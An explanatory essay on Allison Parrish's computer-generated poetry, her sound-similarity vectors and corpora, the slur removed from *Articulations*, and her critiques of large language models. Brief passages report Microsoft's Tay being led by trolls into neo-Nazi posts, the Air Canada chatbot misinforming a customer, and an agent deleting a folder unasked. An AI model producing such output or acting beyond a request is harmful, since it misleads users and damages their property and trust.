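# Allison Parrish on computer-generated poetry and large language models

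## How does Allison Parrish make poems with a computer?

Computer-generated poetry is verse generated by a program that the poet has written or set up. Artists have made it since the 1960s. Rhizome's *An Excess of Consciousness* ranks "A House of Dust" (1967), by Alison Knowles and James Tenney, as the best-remembered early work. Their program filled the gaps in a fixed stanza, and one resulting stanza describes a house of weeds with electric light and very tall inhabitants. Allison Parrish, a poet, programmer and game designer, has worked in this tradition since the 2000s. She teaches at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), which combines design, technology and the arts.

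Parrish comes from West Bountiful, Utah. O'Reilly's author biography, *Allison Parrish*, lists a linguistics degree from Berkeley and a software career that led to a post as chief technology officer of a New York digital agency in 2012. Parrish earned a master's degree at ITP in 2008, and NYU ITP's *Allison Parrish* lists Parrish as an Associate Arts Professor. An older NYU ITP biography also lists a residency as digital creative writer at Fordham University from 2014 to 2016.

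Parrish first reached a large public with @everyword, a bot (an automatic account) on Twitter. From 2007 to 2014 it posted a list of about 100,000 English words in alphabetical order, one every half hour, and it ended with more than 100,000 followers. In *Beautiful and Useless Coding*, a conversation with the podcaster Adam Gordon Bell, Parrish traced the idea to John Simon's *Every Icon*, a program that steps through every possible black-and-white pattern on a 32-by-32 grid. People were calling Twitter useless at the time, so Parrish, then a graduate student, decided to post every word there to see what would happen. The program needed only a list and a timer. Its effects came from where the words appeared, as when "lunch" might turn up between two friends' messages and make a reader hungry.

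### Corpora, models and vectors

A corpus is the collection of texts that a program draws on or learns from, such as the word list behind @everyword. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to stretches of text, so it can pick a likely next word, as a phone does when it offers to finish a message. Parrish told Bell that the Dadaist Tristan Tzara's recipe for a poem counts as a language model. The recipe is to cut up a newspaper article, shake the words in a bag and copy them down in the order they come out. A word that occurs ten times in the article is ten times as likely to come out first as a word that occurs once, but the words already drawn have almost no influence on the next one.

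A Markov model picks the next word at random, weighted by how often each word followed the last few words in its corpus. Suppose the corpus is "the sea is calm, the sea is deep, the sky is deep", and the model uses only the previous word. "Sea" follows "the" twice and "sky" follows it once, so the model picks "sky" after "the" one time in three. It picks "calm" after "is" one time in three. Starting from "the", it therefore has a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance of writing "the sky is calm", a line that isn't in the corpus.

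A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, also predicts text, but it uses a neural network, which is made of many simple arithmetic units. To train the network, a computer adjusts the units' settings, example by example, until the predictions improve. An LLM has billions of these settings, called parameters, and learns from a very large body of text. Anyone who downloads and runs an LLM is using a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained, usually on text the user did not choose. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For instance, a poet could fine-tune an LLM on a few hundred sonnets to make its output more like a sonnet.

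The most important concept for Parrish's own books is the vector, a list of numbers that places a word or line as a point in space, so that similar items lie close together. A colour on a screen, for example, is a vector of three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Orange (255, 165, 0) lies 50 units from gold (255, 215, 0) and about 330 from navy (0, 0, 128). A program can also average these points, and in one talk Parrish worked out the average colour of *Dracula*.

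Most word vectors place words by meaning. As Parrish explained to Bell, a program can make a large table with a row for every word and a column for every context, and count how often each word appears in each context. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" end up close together because both follow "this", "last" and "next". Placing them close together despite their different meanings is a known weakness of the method.

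### From meaning to sound

Parrish used vectors of this kind before turning to sound. "Frankenstein-Genesis" (2016) blends a passage of Mary Shelley's novel into the opening of the Bible by averaging the vectors of their words, with weights that shift as the poem goes on. The vectors came from Google's Word2Vec tool. E-flux's *Digging and Sinking and Drifting* points out that the middle of the poem contains "keyloggers", "helluva" and "blitzed", which are in neither book and can only have come from the tool's vocabulary. For *The Average Novel* (2017), Parrish averaged the vectors of every text labelled as fiction in Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and got a text made up mostly of the word "and". Parrish did not much like the result but published it as a guide for future research.

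Parrish moved on partly as a matter of taste. In *Articulations and Compasses*, a short note on the two works that followed, Parrish wrote that meaning "has always seemed like a secondary feature of poetry to me". Nearly all existing tools for comparing texts compared meanings, so Parrish had to build one that compared sounds.

### *Articulations*

Parrish started with over two million lines of public-domain verse from Project Gutenberg to make *Articulations* (2018), her first full-length book of computer-generated poetry. The book has two parts. "Tongues" is a single 72-page prose poem in which each line leads to another that sounds like it. "Trees" has 25 poems whose lines share a grammatical pattern.

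Parrish published the technique for sound a year earlier, in *Poetic Sound Similarity Vectors Using Phonetic Features* (2017). It starts from pronunciation because English spelling is a poor guide to sound. For example, "here" and "there" end in the same four letters but do not rhyme. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a file from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the sounds of each word in a notation that a program can read. The version Parrish used has 133,852 entries. Joining the entries for the words in a line gives the sounds of the line. In the 2017 experiment, Parrish left out any line with a word missing from the dictionary.

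The next step breaks each sound into features, most of which describe what the mouth does. B is bilabial (made with both lips), a stop (the air is blocked completely for a moment) and voiced. P is also a bilabial stop, but voiceless. "Back" is therefore closer to "pack" than to "hack", which a comparison of whole letters or sounds would miss.

A made-up example with only three features, much cruder than Parrish's program, shows how features become distances. To make a nasal sound, such as M, a speaker sends air through the nose.

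| Word | Bilabial | Nasal | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| mob | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bomb | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| kit | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The distance between "mob" and "kit" is the square root of (2 − 0)² + (1 − 0)² + (1 − 2)², which is √6, or about 2.45. The distance between "mob" and "bomb" is 0 because the final B of "bomb" is silent and is not counted, and order does not affect the counts.

Parrish's program accounts for the order of sounds by counting pairs of features from neighbouring sounds, with extra markers for the beginning and end of the word. In "ring", the R has two features, the vowel four and the NG two. This gives eight pairs between the R and the vowel, eight between the vowel and the NG, and two with each marker, for a total of 20. The program then repeats the count with the sounds reversed, because Parrish wanted mirrored words such as "tack" and "cat" to count as similar. "Mob" and "bomb"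 therefore stay close, as they do in a plain count of features. The pairs do separate "stop" from "spot", which a plain count would treat as identical. The S is next to a sound made with the tongue behind the teeth in "stop", and next to one made with the lips in "spot".

This produces 949 different pairs over the whole dictionary, so each word gets 949 numbers. Parrish reduced them to 50 with principal component analysis, a standard technique that looks for the few combinations of columns along which the entries differ most. Parrish chose 50 by trial and error, and did the work on inexpensive consumer hardware. The reduced numbers are harder to interpret. In Parrish's class notebook *phonetic similarity*, the entry for "Warner" starts −1.18, 1.88, −1.10, and none of those numbers stands for anything as simple as "has an M in it". Anyone can still check the feature table and the counting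 rules.

Parrish checked whether the distances matched what people hear by comparing them with experiments from 1973, in which Vitz and Winkler asked American English speakers to score the similarity of words from 0 to 4. In one experiment, Parrish's measure had a correlation of 0.958 with the listeners' scores, compared with 0.917 for Vitz and Winkler's own formula. In another, Parrish's measure was slightly behind, at 0.776 to their 0.795. It did much worse on words of one syllable, at 0.646 to their 0.941. This weakness may matter little for lines of verse, which are long strings of sounds, but the 2017 paper has no listening test on whole lines.

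Composing the poem is the simplest part. The program picks a line at random, adds the nearest line it has not yet used, and repeats from there until the text is long enough. Skipping used lines keeps it from circling among the same few. Parrish calls this a random walk, though in the 2017 version only the first line is chosen at random. The class notebook has a looser variant for single words, which chooses at random among the closest neighbours. This lets it wander further, but it may return to a word it has already used. Starting from "allison", it passes through "isolate", "oscillate" and "ocelot", and later gets stuck for a while among "pastes", "misstates" and "tastes".

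A sample in the 2017 paper moves from an "hour of prayer" to an "hour of parting", then through "towering" and "power" to "flowers", and from a "purple aster" to a "purpose stern". "Tongues" does the same at book length. A typical passage reads "Clatter, spatter, dash and patter, in tattered cloak of army pattern". Each line keeps its original author's grammar, so the text makes sense for a few words at a time before the meaning shifts. In "Trees" the lines are alike in syntax, as when "Wring one repentant moan" comes just before "Thinking one serious thought".

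Rhizome and Parrish disagree about who wrote such a poem. Rhizome sees the poet as neither its author nor its composer, only as the person who writes the program that composes it and selects the program's material. Parrish has pointed out that Jackson Pollock did not share credit with a paintbrush. The method favours Parrish's view, at least on composition, because someone had to decide that lips and nasality matter, that reversed words should count as alike, and that 50 numbers were enough. A different decision on any of these would have produced a different book. This argument does not extend to the wording of the individual lines, all of which comes from earlier poets.

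### *Compasses* and *Wendit Tnce Inf*

The vectors allow a kind of arithmetic with sound. When Parrish added the vector for "fizz" to the one for "theology", the nearest word in the dictionary was "physiology". Parrish also "tinted" Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken" by adding to every word a portion of "kiki", a nonsense word that people tend to associate with spiky shapes. Frost's "not" became "knotty". In a second version, tinted with the rounder "babu", it became "knob". These operations can only return words already in the dictionary, so if the sum lands in an empty region, the program returns the closest one.

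*Compasses*, a chapbook from 2019, fills in the empty regions with invented words. Parrish trained a neural network with two parts, a "sounder-out" that turns a spelling into a vector for its sound, and a "speller" that turns a vector back into a plausible spelling. The 2017 paper had already proposed a neural network as a way past the limits of the dictionary. Each poem begins with four words from a list that Parrish wrote by hand, set at the points of a compass. Parrish explained in a conference talk that these are the names of members of well-known quartets. The program finds the vector halfway between each pair of neighbouring points, and the speller turns it into a word. The word in the centre comes from the average of all eight vectors. The invented words include "senticels" and "adtician", which look like English and can be read aloud easily. According to NYU Tisch's *Allison Parrish*,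 the work received an honorary mention in the 2021 Prix Ars Electronica, a prize for media art.

*Wendit Tnce Inf* (Parrish and Ryan, 2022) explores the look of print rather than sound. Parrish and Ryan describe its contents as asemic prose poems, meaning writing with no readable content. Parrish made them with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The first is trained to produce images that the second misclassifies as real. Parrish trained several GANs from scratch on pictures of English words: one on words in lower case, one on words with punctuation at the end, one on words with an initial capital and one on words in a second typeface. Another program arranges the resulting shapes in lines, as a typesetter would. From a distance, the unreadable page looks like ordinary prose. James Ryan,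 who runs Aleator Press in Minneapolis, printed the book by letterpress and bound it by hand.

Both works depend on machine learning, so Parrish does not reject neural networks in favor of hand-written rules. Unlike an LLM, each network has one narrow job that doesn't involve writing fluent sentences. Parrish trained one for spelling and the other for the shapes of printed words. Parrish has also used some pretrained material, such as Word2Vec, and a thread on the course page ml5.js' *Language Models* refers to using large pretrained models "sparingly".

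### Aims and influences

Parrish told Bell that poetry, for the purposes of this work, means "forms of language that call attention to language's materiality". There are many ways to ask for the salt, and poetry in this sense draws attention to how they differ on the page or in the mouth when someone reads them. Parrish acknowledges that many poets care about other things. In the same interview, Parrish stood by an earlier remark about wanting to punch language in the face with a computer, explaining that the aim was to show how arbitrary language is and how it can impose a view of the world on people who never agreed to it.

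Parrish told Joanne McNeil in *Turning Poetry into Art* (2023) that the ideal is to produce "something new, something that hasn't been seen before", because the tools take the writer out of the usual process of composition. A program that writes like a competent human poet would be of little use for that. ChatGPT was in the news by then, and Parrish felt obliged to add that the point was not to put poets out of a job. A year earlier, in Reboot's *Computational Poetry ft. Allison Parrish*, Shira Abramovich had similarly observed that research on language models mostly aims at text that could pass for a person's, while Parrish puts glitches into human language.

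Parrish also has a more personal reason for working this way. She is a trans woman, and in her introduction to the 2015 book of @everyword, quoted in e-flux, she recalls giving up stories when young because anything heartfelt might have revealed too much. She replaced them with "programs that let me speak without having to say anything at all". She wrote that conventional language had not been made with a trans woman's voice in mind, and that procedures and borrowed words were a way round it.

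Parrish's literary models are mostly from the avant-garde. A high-school teacher assigned the class Gertrude Stein, the modernist whose prose repeats and varies plain words until their sound stands out, and a quotation from Stein opens the introduction to *Articulations*. Tzara's bag of words came from Dada, the anti-art movement of the First World War years, as did the sound poet Hugo Ball. The 2017 paper cites Ball and Kurt Schwitters as the tradition behind the sound vectors. Parrish also relates the work to Oulipo, a French group of writers and mathematicians, founded in 1960, who write under strict formal rules. The closer models for *Compasses* mentioned in the talk include Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" and Aram Saroyan's one-word poem "lighght", which would mean nothing to a reader who did not know how English spelling works.

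## What does Parrish require of source texts and of the poet who uses them?

Every line in *Articulations* was written by an earlier poet, so choosing the program's source texts is a large part of writing the book. In interviews, software notes and a 2016 talk, Parrish has explained how to choose these texts and what a poet owes readers afterwards.

### Choosing a source

Some people make poems from the suggestions that Google's search box offers as a user types. In a February 2020 interview that Judy Heflin included in an MIT thesis, Parrish objected that such poems would be "perpetuating Google's values". Google decides what its search box suggests, and anyone who writes with it adopts those decisions without seeing them. For a class, Parrish built a poetry autocomplete that drew on Project Gutenberg instead.

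The exercise led to two public corpora. *Gutenberg, dammit*, released in August 2018, holds every plain-text file in Project Gutenberg up to June 2016. Parrish says most of its books come with a record of the title, subject, copyright status and author's dates of birth and death. The Gutenberg Poetry Corpus holds only verse. Parrish's abstract for *A Project Gutenberg Poetry Corpus* describes its lines as "automatically curated", meaning that a program selected what looked like poetry. *Allison Parrish's Gutenberg Poetry Corpus*, a page on the machine-learning data site Hugging Face, gives the total as 3,085,117 lines from 1,191 books, with each line labeled by its book's number. The line "And retreated, baffled, beaten," for example, is labeled 19, the number for Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha*.

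In an artist statement for New Frameworks, a Brown University project that preserves digital writing, Parrish describes trying to make resources that "enrich the commons" and reflect Parrish's own values. The source texts can reflect different values. Project Gutenberg consists mostly of English-language literature from the 18th and 19th centuries, and it depends on volunteers. A student who swaps Google's autocomplete for Parrish's replaces a company's preferences with those of the writers and the volunteers who typed up their books, but the student can open the books and see what those preferences were.

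Parrish also gave up control of the poetry corpus by releasing it under CC0, a legal tool for waiving one's rights in a work. A company could train a commercial model on it without asking her, and Hugging Face lists it as material for language modelling.

Parrish has also worked with much smaller sources. *The Ephemerides*, a bot that ran from 2015 until changes to Twitter's software stopped it in 2017, posted random space-probe images from a NASA database, each with a short generated poem. The words came from two old books, Sepharial's *Astrology: How to Make and Read Your Own Horoscope* and R. M. Ballantyne's *The Ocean and Its Wonders*. A reader might see a picture of Saturn above a poem that mixes words about ice and open water with words from a book that treats planets as influences on human lives.

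Parrish told Garcia in *Twitter Poems from Outer Space* that she wanted the poems to produce "vertigo in the face of the infinite", and said that much of the effect came from the source texts. The same program would have written very different poems if it had run on Charles Dickens and Dr. Seuss. A poet whose program draws on two books can read all of the source text and choose it for its mood, which is impossible with three million lines.

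### What the public domain leaves open

Parrish told McNeil that a work being in the public domain, meaning copyright does not cover it, is "a good starting point" but does not necessarily make it ethical to use. The notes to the corpus *Gutenberg, dammit* make the same point. They also warn that some Project Gutenberg books are still in copyright, so users need to check each record. Parrish left offensive books in the corpus because they might have academic or historical value, and asked users to take care with them, though the notes don't explain how.

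*Hiawatha* shows why a poet who wants to take care can't rely on the copyright record alone. The poem has long been out of copyright, so nobody needs permission to reuse a line. But Longfellow took much of its material from Ojibwe stories that the ethnographer Henry Rowe Schoolcraft had collected. A book's record has no space for the people whose stories the author used, so the poet would have to learn about them elsewhere.

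Consent is a difficult test to apply to dead authors because they can't give or refuse it. Lawmakers decide when copyright ends, so its expiry isn't evidence of what a particular poet would have wanted. Parrish gathered the verse for *Articulations* without regard to any such wishes, and describes the lines in a note on the book as "scraped in bulk". The best defence is that this doesn't cause the usual harms. A poet who died in 1834 can't lose a commission to *Articulations*, and a book that uses a line here and there is no substitute for that poet's collected works. Living writers can lose income, and companies that train LLMs on their work could ask them first. But this difference shows only that the dead have less to lose. Someone might still care, while alive, about being quoted out of context after death.

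Parrish's case for borrowing is based more on power than on permission. In the introduction to the @everyword book, which e-flux quotes, Parrish describes appropriation as a strategy of writers "whom language leaves behind", and cites the novelist Kathy Acker, who "ran into the language of others". This is a good reason to take lines from Longfellow or Coleridge, whose places in English literature are secure, but a poor one to take an Ojibwe story, because English literature had left the storytellers behind too.

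### Answering for the output

After *Articulations* had gone to print, an antisemitic slur turned up in one of its lines, which came from Samuel Taylor Coleridge. The first printing was destroyed, and Parrish paid for a second, which left out only that line.

This went against one of Parrish's rules, which is not to edit what a program produces. A poet who follows the rule can still change the program or the corpus and run it again. *The Ephemerides* is typical. Parrish told Garcia that it took a lot of tweaking, mostly to how the program handled language, and that it was fine for the results to stay a little glitchy. The rule also helps readers learn about the method from the poem, because they can't tell which effects came from the procedure if the poet quietly rewrites the weak lines.

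Parrish could have kept to the rule by deleting Coleridge's line from the corpus and generating the book again. But in "Tongues" the program chooses each line for its closeness in sound to the one before, so removing one line changes the next choice and possibly every choice after that. If the slur was in "Tongues", a new run could have replaced much of a finished poem. Cutting the line by hand broke the rule once and left the rest of the book as it was. Leaving it in would have kept to the rule but subjected Jewish readers to a slur for the sake of a procedure they had no reason to care about.

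The decision also complicates a common reading of Parrish's work. In the Reboot essay, Abramovich argues that Parrish exposes the bias in all models by training models on well-documented texts and letting them repeat whatever oddities the texts contain. Here a program repeated a slur from its source, and Parrish removed it. Readers need some sign that a slur is there to expose bias, and a slur in the middle of a sound poem comes with none.

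Parrish had already accepted responsibility in principle. Shortly before the book came out, Parrish said in Vice's interview *What it Means to Be an ‘Experimental Computer Poet’* that the people who make algorithms are "ultimately responsible for them", and that this "works both ways". The maker gets the credit for a good poem and the blame for a bad one. This is why Parrish doesn't credit algorithms as authors, just as Pollock didn't credit a brush. Unlike a human co-author, a program could not have apologised for the slur or paid half the printer's bill.

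Rhizome asks whether an algorithm might earn a credit when the poet uses it but did not write it. By Parrish's argument, the poet is responsible for the result, having chosen to use the algorithm and published what it produced. But a person can be responsible for a text without being its author. The editor of an anthology, for example, has to answer for a slur in one of its poems despite not having written the poem. The withdrawn printing supports Parrish's claim to be responsible for every word of *Articulations*, including the words Coleridge wrote.

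### Would a known corpus have prevented it?

Parrish knew the verse came from Project Gutenberg, but the slur still got through. Knowing where a corpus comes from is very different from knowing what is in it. Reading two million lines at five seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Parrish told Bell that finding every Bible verse about clouds would once have taken a monastery of monks, and that one person can now do such jobs with a computer. The monks would have read the verses as they searched, but a person using a computer does not need to.

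The finished book, *Articulations*, has 120 pages, which a person can read in a day or two, so a careful reading before printing was practical. That reading might still have failed, because "Tongues" carries the reader along by sound and changes subject every few words, which makes a single offensive phrase easy to miss. A second reader assigned to look for slurs would have had a better chance of finding one.

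Some bot makers also used automatic filters. Beau Gunderson told Sonya Mann, creator of the website *Exolymph*, about running one on a bot that paired lines from the news with lines from rap songs. However, a filter stops only the words on its list, and a modern list may not include an insult from Coleridge's time.

Parrish had harshly criticized other people for this kind of failure. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot that imitated what users posted to it, and trolls soon got it to produce neo-Nazi statements. Mann quotes Parrish telling a chat group for bot makers that it "seems unfathomable" that nobody involved had thought of such obvious problems. By that standard, Parrish should have expected some antisemitism in two million lines of mostly 18th- and 19th-century verse. Parrish also had an advantage over Microsoft, because the texts were fixed before the program ran and strangers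 could not add to them.

Because the corpus was known, the line could be explained. The program had copied it whole, so a search of the source texts could lead back to Coleridge, and Parrish could then remove the line from both the source and the book. The book numbers in the released poetry corpus make this kind of search easy for other users. They may well need it, because *Gutenberg, dammit* includes offensive books by design and probably contains the same line.

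### Showing the method

Parrish gave the talk "Programming is Forgetting" at the Open Hardware Summit on 7 October 2016. The blog post *Literature Review 1* (2020) explains that the talk replied to the "hacker ethic" described by the journalist Steven Levy in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, and ended with an alternative. Parrish mainly argued that every program leaves part of the world out, because a programmer has to turn things into data before a computer can work on them, and anything that doesn't fit the chosen categories is lost. Parrish replaced Levy's principle that all information should be free with questions about whose labour produced the data, which assumptions are built into it and what it omits.

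Parrish's own programs also leave material out. The 2017 sound experiment omitted any line containing a word missing from its pronouncing dictionary. *Our Arrival* (2015), a computer-generated travel diary, left things out on purpose. Its program collected about 5,700 sentences from Project Gutenberg whose subject was a natural object or phenomenon and that did not mention a person, then shuffled their parts. The diary describes an expedition through landscapes with almost nobody in them. In an essay that e-flux quotes, Parrish connects this to feeling unwelcome in much of the world as a trans woman, and calls the book a utopia in the literal sense of "no place". Parrish also calls it "an erasure of an erasure", because accounts of the frontier had already left out the people who lived there. The omission serves the book, but readers have to know about it to understand its purpose.

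In the New Frameworks statement, Parrish applies this aim to the poems, trying to make work that "wears its own production on its sleeve", and admits that it doesn't always succeed. Parrish's reason is that software enforces particular ways of dividing up language, and the poems can show that people could have divided it differently. In Parrish's view, makers of commercial AI draw artists' attention away from the material their systems depend on, including the training data, and a public corpus for poets does a little to counter this.

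Programmers have good reason to think that Parrish achieves this. The Brown team that preserved the two corpora packaged them with the software they require, so that they would keep working on later computers. According to New Frameworks' *stream of lines of poetry*, Parrish's instructions were so easy to follow that this packaging at first seemed redundant.

Someone with only the printed book sees much less. Rhizome notes that readers of "Tongues" know there is source code but can't see most of the order it creates, apart from repetition and alphabetical runs. The introduction explains the method in general terms, but nothing on the page explains why one line follows another. An annotated edition could give the source of every line, but Rhizome argues that this would defeat Parrish's purpose by putting the lines back into their old contexts. A separate index of sources, printed at the back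 or posted online, would mostly avoid that problem. It would also have given a proofreader a list of poets whose lines were worth checking again.

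## Why does Parrish object to large language models, and do the arguments hold?

Parrish expects a poet to know where a poem's words came from and to show how the program arranged them. Companies that sell LLMs usually tell their users little about either. Parrish raised objections beyond this secrecy in remarks in 2020, a talk in 2021, a magazine interview in 2023 and another talk in February 2024. Some apply to all generated text, so they also raise a difficulty for Parrish's own work. Others are about how companies collect writing and treat the people who produce it.

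### Can generated text promise anything?

Parrish's 2021 talk "Language models can only write poetry" draws on speech-act theory, the study of what people do by speaking, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed in the 1950s. Suppose a man tells a friend, "I'll be back on Friday." The locution is the sentence itself, with its ordinary meaning. The illocutionary force is what he does in saying it, which could be making a promise, a prediction or, if the friend owes him money, a threat. The perlocutionary effect is how the words affect the friend, who may feel reassured or frightened.

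Generated text has a locution, because people can read it, and perlocutionary effects, because it can amuse or upset them. On Parrish's account it lacks illocutionary force. A program that picks likely next words may print "I promise", but it takes on no obligation. Austin thought something similar happened to promises in verse, which don't legally bind the poet. *The Performative Limits of Poetry*, a philosophy paper on this part of his theory, quotes his remark that such an utterance is "in a peculiar way hollow or void" when an actor speaks it on stage or a poet puts it in a poem.

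The step from having no illocutionary force to being poetry is weaker. A random string of words has no illocutionary force either, and few people would call it a poem for that reason. In the conversation with Bell, Parrish defined poetry as language that calls attention to its materiality. A bland generated email about a meeting doesn't meet that definition, since nothing in it makes a reader notice the sound or look of the words. The title holds only if "poetry" means any text that commits nobody to anything.

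Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* has a more careful version of the idea. According to Programmable Mutter's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, Weatherby holds that language can produce new forms without anyone intending them, and calls this capacity poetry. A poem joins poetry to an intention, so an LLM can write poetry, but "only a person can write a poem". On this view, Parrish's books can contain poems, because Parrish supplies the intention by building the program, choosing the texts and publishing the result. So can a book by someone who does all this with an LLM.

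Since 2021 people have also begun to use generated text to carry out tasks. AI agents, which are LLMs connected to tools such as email, send messages and run code. If a user asks an agent to cancel a gym membership and it writes "I hereby cancel my membership", the gym will end the membership. The natural explanation is that the user cancelled it, as they could have done by signing a printed form.

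When a program writes something nobody asked for, it is harder to say whose act it is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and made the airline pay. Parrish has said that the makers of algorithms are responsible for them, and would presumably approve. But the ruling also shows that generated text can bind somebody once a company uses it. Generated code can even have direct effects that nobody intended, as when an agent deletes a folder. Parrish's claim is sound for text that nobody has adopted or acted on, which is a much smaller category than it was in 2021.

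### Collage and the ransom note

Parrish gave the talk "Language models can only write ransom notes" at New York University's Digital Theory Lab in February 2024. A post on Wiley Wiggins's website, *I would prefer for my poems to not also be threats*, quotes the opening, in which Parrish calls LLM output a kind of collage. That summer Parrish presented the talk to a class at the School for Poetic Computation (SFPC). According to SFPC's *Experimental Writing through Human-Scale Natural Language Models* (2024), Parrish argued in the talk that "all automated text composition is a form of collage".

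A film kidnapper cuts letters out of newspapers so that the police can't recognise the handwriting, and the family receives a message made from the print of many people who didn't send it. The ransom note comparison suits LLMs well, except that a model's text appears in one smooth typeface that hides the joins. It is less clear why the result should be a threat, since a threat is usually an illocutionary act and Parrish had argued that generated text performs none. One way to reconcile the two talks is to look at who sends the note. Cut-out letters become a threat when someone holding a hostage posts them. A company that holds writers' work and can sell a substitute for it is in a somewhat similar position. On this reading, the threat depends on consent and livelihoods, not on the collage itself.

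Parrish makes collages too. The pieces are whole lines in *Articulations* and pairs of words in a Markov model that looks back one word. An LLM works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and sometimes joins them into words that hardly anyone uses. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found "unrelentless" in 20 poems by the Qwen models and a "dimened room" in the work of another model. It isn't very informative to call this collage when the pieces are so small, because every poem in English is an arrangement of the same 26 letters.

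The pieces can be very long. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, although the largest models they tested had not memorised most of the books. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2025), by Ximing Lu and colleagues, looked at the more usual case of shorter pieces, measuring how much of a text could be put together from snippets already on the web. Professional writers scored 66.2% higher for originality than LLMs on average, though their work still contained many phrases that others had already used.

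The main reply to Parrish rests on that overlap. Dan Power, in a PhD thesis at Lancaster University, argues that texts assembled by humans do not differ fundamentally from those assembled by AI. Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* draws on a novel by Gene Wolfe in which a prisoner speaks only in sentences learned by rote. The narrator realises that ordinary people use set phrases too, and that one could often guess the end of a friend's sentence from its beginning.

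Parrish could accept all this, because a poet who has borrowed two million lines has no reason to insist that human writing is made from nothing. "Collage" puts LLMs in a tradition that includes Tzara's bag of words and Parrish's own books, and it raises the questions people ask about any collage, such as where the pieces came from.

### Whose voices?

In an undated thread that ml5.js quotes, Parrish wrote that it is important to know "whose voices I'm speaking with" and to understand how the output got its shape. These are separate demands, because a poet might have a complete list of a model's sources and still not know why it produced a particular line.

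In the 2023 interview, Parrish told McNeil that programs such as ChatGPT chew up two decades of the internet and draw on what is left. Parrish compared generating text this way to running an engine on methane from "decomposing corpses in a graveyard", which became the headline of HOLO's *Allison Parrish Likens Generative AI Use to Powering Engine With Corpses* (2023). The comparison is odd coming from the maker of *Articulations*, since most of that book's contributors are dead. But their lines survive whole in the book, and a search can identify who wrote them, whereas methane can't be traced to a particular corpse.

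OpenAI trained ChatGPT on posts by people who were mostly still alive, without asking their permission. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024) report in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* that many writers are outraged at the use of their work without consent or compensation. Some writers have since been paid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Pollitt (2026) writes in *AI Is Incapable of Poetry* that she would have refused if Anthropic had offered her $15,000 for five pieces of her work. Because a settlement comes after the work has been used, it can compensate a writer like Pollitt but can't restore her chance to refuse.

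Parrish's summer class shows how consent can work on a small scale. According to SFPC, each student added about 1,000 words to a shared document, including journal entries, love notes and essays. The students then cut up and recombined one another's writing with Markov models and other simple programs, and sometimes recognised their own phrases in a classmate's poem. They knew what the class would do with their words and could ask a classmate to stop. A few thousand words are enough for a Markov model, but far too few to train an LLM from scratch.

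The Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released in 2025, is an attempt to do better on the larger scale. It contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including books from Project Gutenberg. The team trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it and found that they performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama at that size. Those Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind today's best, but the result still undercuts the claim that nobody can build a useful LLM without taking text from unwilling people.

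An open licence is a weaker form of consent than Parrish's students gave. Someone who put one on a blog in 2012 agreed to let strangers reuse the posts, but probably wasn't thinking of LLMs. Many open licences also require users to credit the author, which a model's output normally doesn't do. Parrish's remark that the public domain is only a starting point applies to open licences too.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, can help identify whose words a model is repeating. It takes a passage written by one of the institute's OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches, and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. If a model had copied Coleridge's slur word for word, a poet could have traced it this way. However, the developers warn that a match doesn't prove the document caused the output. A phrase that appears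 in hundreds of documents can't be attributed to any one of them, and the tool can't find a borrowed idea in new wording.

The Common Pile therefore deals with much of the consent problem, and OLMoTrace with part of the problem of unknown voices. Somebody could build a similar search for a model trained on the Common Pile, since that text is public. Parrish's other demand would still be unmet, because an exact match doesn't explain how billions of parameters produced the rest of the sentence. Some of Parrish's own work has a milder form of this problem. Parrish can't tell from the network's settings why it spelled an invented word in *Compasses* as it did, but chose the network's training data and used it for only one task.

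### Do the models only repeat the past?

Parrish told McNeil in 2023 that LLMs are "inherently conservative" and that "they encode the past, literally." McNeil herself adds that they default to clichés and stereotypes because they select for what is probable. The two claims need different evidence, since a program can build something strange out of old material, as *Articulations* does, and a writer can produce a cliché about recent events.

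There is plenty of evidence that large language models write clichéd poetry. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) compared 5,700 poems by two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 3,700 from American poetry websites. The generated poems were much more uniform and relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas and words such as "heart", "whisper" and "echo".

Matthews and Hamilton tested newer models on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models write the prompts, so that no single wording would shape the results. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". One model opened a haiku about incarceration with "Cold stone walls confine", and a model from a different company opened its haiku with "Cold steel walls confine".

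Matthews and Hamilton measured such overlap by dividing the number of content words two poems share by the number of distinct content words across both. The two haiku share three words out of 19 ("cold", "walls" and "confine"), a score of about 0.16. That is almost exactly the average for haiku by the same model on the same subject. Couplets, the least repetitive form, averaged 0.08.

They also checked how heavily each model relied on its most common words. The top 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of each model's word appearances, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in a sample of human verse. The real gap is probably smaller, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems, while the human sample had only 1,442 published ones. A larger collection picks up more rare words, so its top 1% contains more words and covers a larger share. The models were also fairly small,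 with at most 32 billion parameters.

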